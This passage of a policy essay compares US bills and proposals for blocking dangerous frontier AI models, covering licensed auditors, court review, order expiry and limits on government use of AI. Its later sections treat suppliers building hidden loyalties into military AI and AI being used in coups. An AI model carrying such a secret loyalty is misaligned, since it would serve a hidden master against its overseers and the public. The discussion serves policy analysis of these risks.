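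Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to apply any relevant methods he had published and include the results in his written finding. If he had published none, he could issue an order without a technical assessment, so a secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason to publish nothing. Congress could close this loophole by requiring published methods for any order, except in the first few days of an emergency. The secretary would also have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but could ignore the advice.

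### Private auditors with a government licence

Ball, who was about to join OpenAI when he wrote his essay, wants private organisations to audit AI companies and the government to license the auditors, as it does in accounting. He argues that private auditors could pay experts more than a government agency can, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad. Some auditors might specialise in hacking, others in biology or in how companies use AI to build better AI. The government could make certification compulsory, or reward certified companies with contracts or some protection from lawsuits.

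Auditors could also make political interference harder, because an administration would have to persuade a private organisation to find fault with a model or act without the organisation's support. Ball described an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan as very close to his idea, and they carried its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require a frontier developer to have an auditor if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

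An auditor may become too friendly with the company that pays it, as happened with Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The bill requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, but a company might still look for a lenient one. Suppose five auditors would each catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer that could try them in turn until one approved would get the model through 41% of the time, compared with 10% if the government assigned one auditor at random. This favours random assignment, which Anthropic suggested for high-stakes cases.

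An auditor may also become too afraid of the government. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who grants and revokes auditors' licences. The bill lists the grounds for revocation, but one is that new technology has made an auditor's methods obsolete. AI changes so fast that an official could say that of almost any method. An auditor might therefore stop approving a model the president disliked, for fear of losing its licence.

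Lawsuits would put little pressure on auditors. Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade more firms to take on risky audits, but it would give up much of the deterrence that Hanson and Weil want from liability, and the threat of losing a licence would have to make up for the loss.

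Ball also answers the objection that auditors would only check whether a company follows its own safety plan. He accepts the criticism as legitimate but says that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent plan, and that auditors working inside the companies would learn. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would go further and judge whether a company has reduced a model's risks enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh them. Honest auditors could easily disagree about that. Fathom (2026), a non-profit with which Ball is affiliated, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

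There is already some evidence that outside reviewers can find errors in a company's own report. In November 2026, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August and said that it understated how much AI progress at the company was accelerating, even though Anthropic had the expert staff and the opportunity to get this right. However, the public had to rely heavily on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its estimate of the acceleration, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

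METR's finding supports outside review, but it is not evidence about state regulators. METR is a private organisation that cannot block a model, holds no government licence and does not answer to a minister, and Anthropic chose to give it access. A regulator could demand the same data from an unwilling company, but a president could pressure the regulator to reach a particular conclusion.

### Courts, expiry dates and Congress

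Judicial review makes officials justify their decisions to someone they do not control. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could ask for a quick hearing within the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to a federal court in Washington. The AI Kill Switch Act is harsher, giving a company 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued the order to reconsider it. The request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Pentagon's label on Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic won in California, but neither bill would send cases there.

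Judges can be slow, and they often defer to officials who cite secret evidence or a war. Expiry dates limit the damage from unjustified orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary would need a fresh finding to renew a final order. Without a renewal, the two together could keep a model off the market for 135 days. If a court suspended an unjustified order within 17 days, as quickly as Judge Lin suspended the ban on Anthropic, the company would lose 17 days instead. If the courts refused to step in, 135 days might ruin a launch because, as Ball points out, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date.

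An expiry date could also end a justified order, because a dangerous model does not become safe after 90 days. The government could renew the order, but renewal may become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since it was declared in 1979.

Congress could also act as a check by cancelling orders, but this check is weakest when the president badly wants to keep an order in place. Neither bill gives Congress a special procedure for cancelling orders, though both require the administration to report orders to it. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto the cancellation. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds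 majority it needed to override him.

Congress could instead make an order lapse unless both houses voted to extend it, so a president would need Congress's active support. But Congress might let a justified order lapse through delay. Obernolte described getting his AI bills through the House as "a frustratingly slow process".

### Limits on the government's own AI

Even a perfect law on blocking models would not stop a government from using AI to spy on its citizens or shoot them. Amodei would ban the police and the army from using fully autonomous weapons at home, but allow their use against foreign enemies. Such a ban would be simple, and violations would be hard to hide. But the army would still own the weapons, and a ruler planning a coup would already intend to break the law. Amodei therefore suggests that judges or a legal review panel might have an off switch for the weapons, though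 this would help only if the commander could not disable it.

He would also stop the government from buying personal data in bulk from companies, which would remove a cheap source of data for mass surveillance. Agencies could still analyse records and camera footage they collect themselves. They might also adopt a secret interpretation of the new law, as the NSA did with the word "relevant".

Forethought wants military AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup, whoever gives the order. This would restore the protection that a soldier's conscience sometimes provides. But Forethought admits it is unclear what an AI should do when the law is ambiguous and people make contradictory claims, such as when two people each claim to be the lawful commander-in-chief after a disputed election. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. Forethought would therefore split command as well,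 so that no one person could direct enough military AI to seize power. Some orders might need approval from several senior officials, which could slow an army in a war.

Buying AI from several suppliers would give some protection against secret loyalties. Suppose an army gets a third of its robots from each of three companies, and each company has an independent 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. Compared with using one supplier, the chance that all the robots are compromised falls from 5% to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least some are compromised rises from 5% to about 14%. Since a few battalions have been enough for past coups, using several suppliers works only if the uncompromised robots would stop the others. It also does little against a government that makes every supplier build in the same obedience.

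Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case. A small firm fighting a regulator could then search the evidence and prepare its arguments as effectively as the government's lawyers. The right would be hard to apply when the government's model is classified.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that removing some would require other people's consent, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. One of its examples, from 2025, was that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. That example looks weaker now, because a year later the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with severe penalties for refusing to change its terms. A statute would be harder to evade and might be popular. Wiblin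 cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say that the military should use it however it wants.

### A model that criticises tariffs

Patel would combine laws against government abuse with bans on specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, without giving officials a general power to approve models. A good test of this approach is his own example of abuse, in which an administration wants to block a model because its answers describe the president's tariffs as misguided.

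If officials have secret discretion, they can say that a model failed a classified test for manipulation and hint that approval will come sooner if its answers change. The company would probably give in, because each week of delay is expensive, and there might be no written order for a court to review.

Under a narrow statute like the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to connect the model to mass casualties or enormous property damage. An opinion about tariffs would not qualify, even if the model's warnings set off a stock market crash, because the bill does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. An unscrupulous secretary would therefore look for a pretext, such as the model's hacking ability, and issue a provisional order. The company could point out that rival models with the same ability were still on sale. It would probably win, but perhaps only after the model had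 been unavailable for the last weeks of an election campaign.

If the law bans only destructive uses, officials have no power to hold the model back, and criticising tariffs is not a crime. Patel's design protects the company best in this case. The president could still threaten its permits or contracts, as he could under the other designs.

### A model that helps make a biological weapon

Suppose a company is about to release a model that would give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. Officials allowed to act in secret and at their own discretion could stop the release within hours, without announcing what the model can do. But they would have to recognise the danger first, and secrecy can hide incompetence as well as favouritism. Ball wrote in June that nobody he knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI, and that staff at the government's AI testing centre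 had reportedly spent much of the crisis after Mythos under an order to stop work.

The FRONTIER Act fits this case well if it covers the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, and an order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company could not defend itself by saying that a competitor's model gives the same help, because the bill exempts only information publicly available from some other kind of source. But the bill would give the secretary no power over a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Smaller developers would not need a licensed auditor. If a company published the model's weights before anyone noticed the danger, no order could recall them.

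The AI Kill Switch Act would probably work worse, because its list of incidents does not include help with a weapon. Unless officials could show a loss of control or another listed incident, they would have to wait until unintended behaviour by the model had killed at least ten people or done $100 million of damage. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to solve problems like cyber intrusions, and he thinks misuse is far more likely. His doubt about speed applies even more to biological weapons, because the bill does not list them as a trigger.

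A ban on destructive uses would make the amateur a criminal but would not stop the company from releasing the model. Police would have to find him before he finished, perhaps with help from DNA suppliers that screen their orders. Patel could extend the ban to companies that knowingly help with such uses. But somebody would then have to test models before release and decide which ones to stop, and Patel's design would become a narrow statute.

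The table gives invented figures for how each design might perform.

| Design | Chance of blocking the tariff critic | Chance of stopping the weapon model |
|---|---|---|
| Secret discretion | 60% | 80% |
| Narrow statute with courts | 10% | 70% |
| Bans on destructive uses only | 2% | 20% |

If the two cases arise equally often, replacing secret discretion with the statute prevents five wrongful blocks for every additional weapon model that gets through. Many people would accept five censored models to prevent one engineered plague, unless they thought the censorship would help bring about lasting tyranny. If the statute could also stop 80% of weapon models, nobody would have to make that choice. People who want to replace official discretion with law therefore have a strong reason to fix the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold as well as strengthen its protection against abuse.
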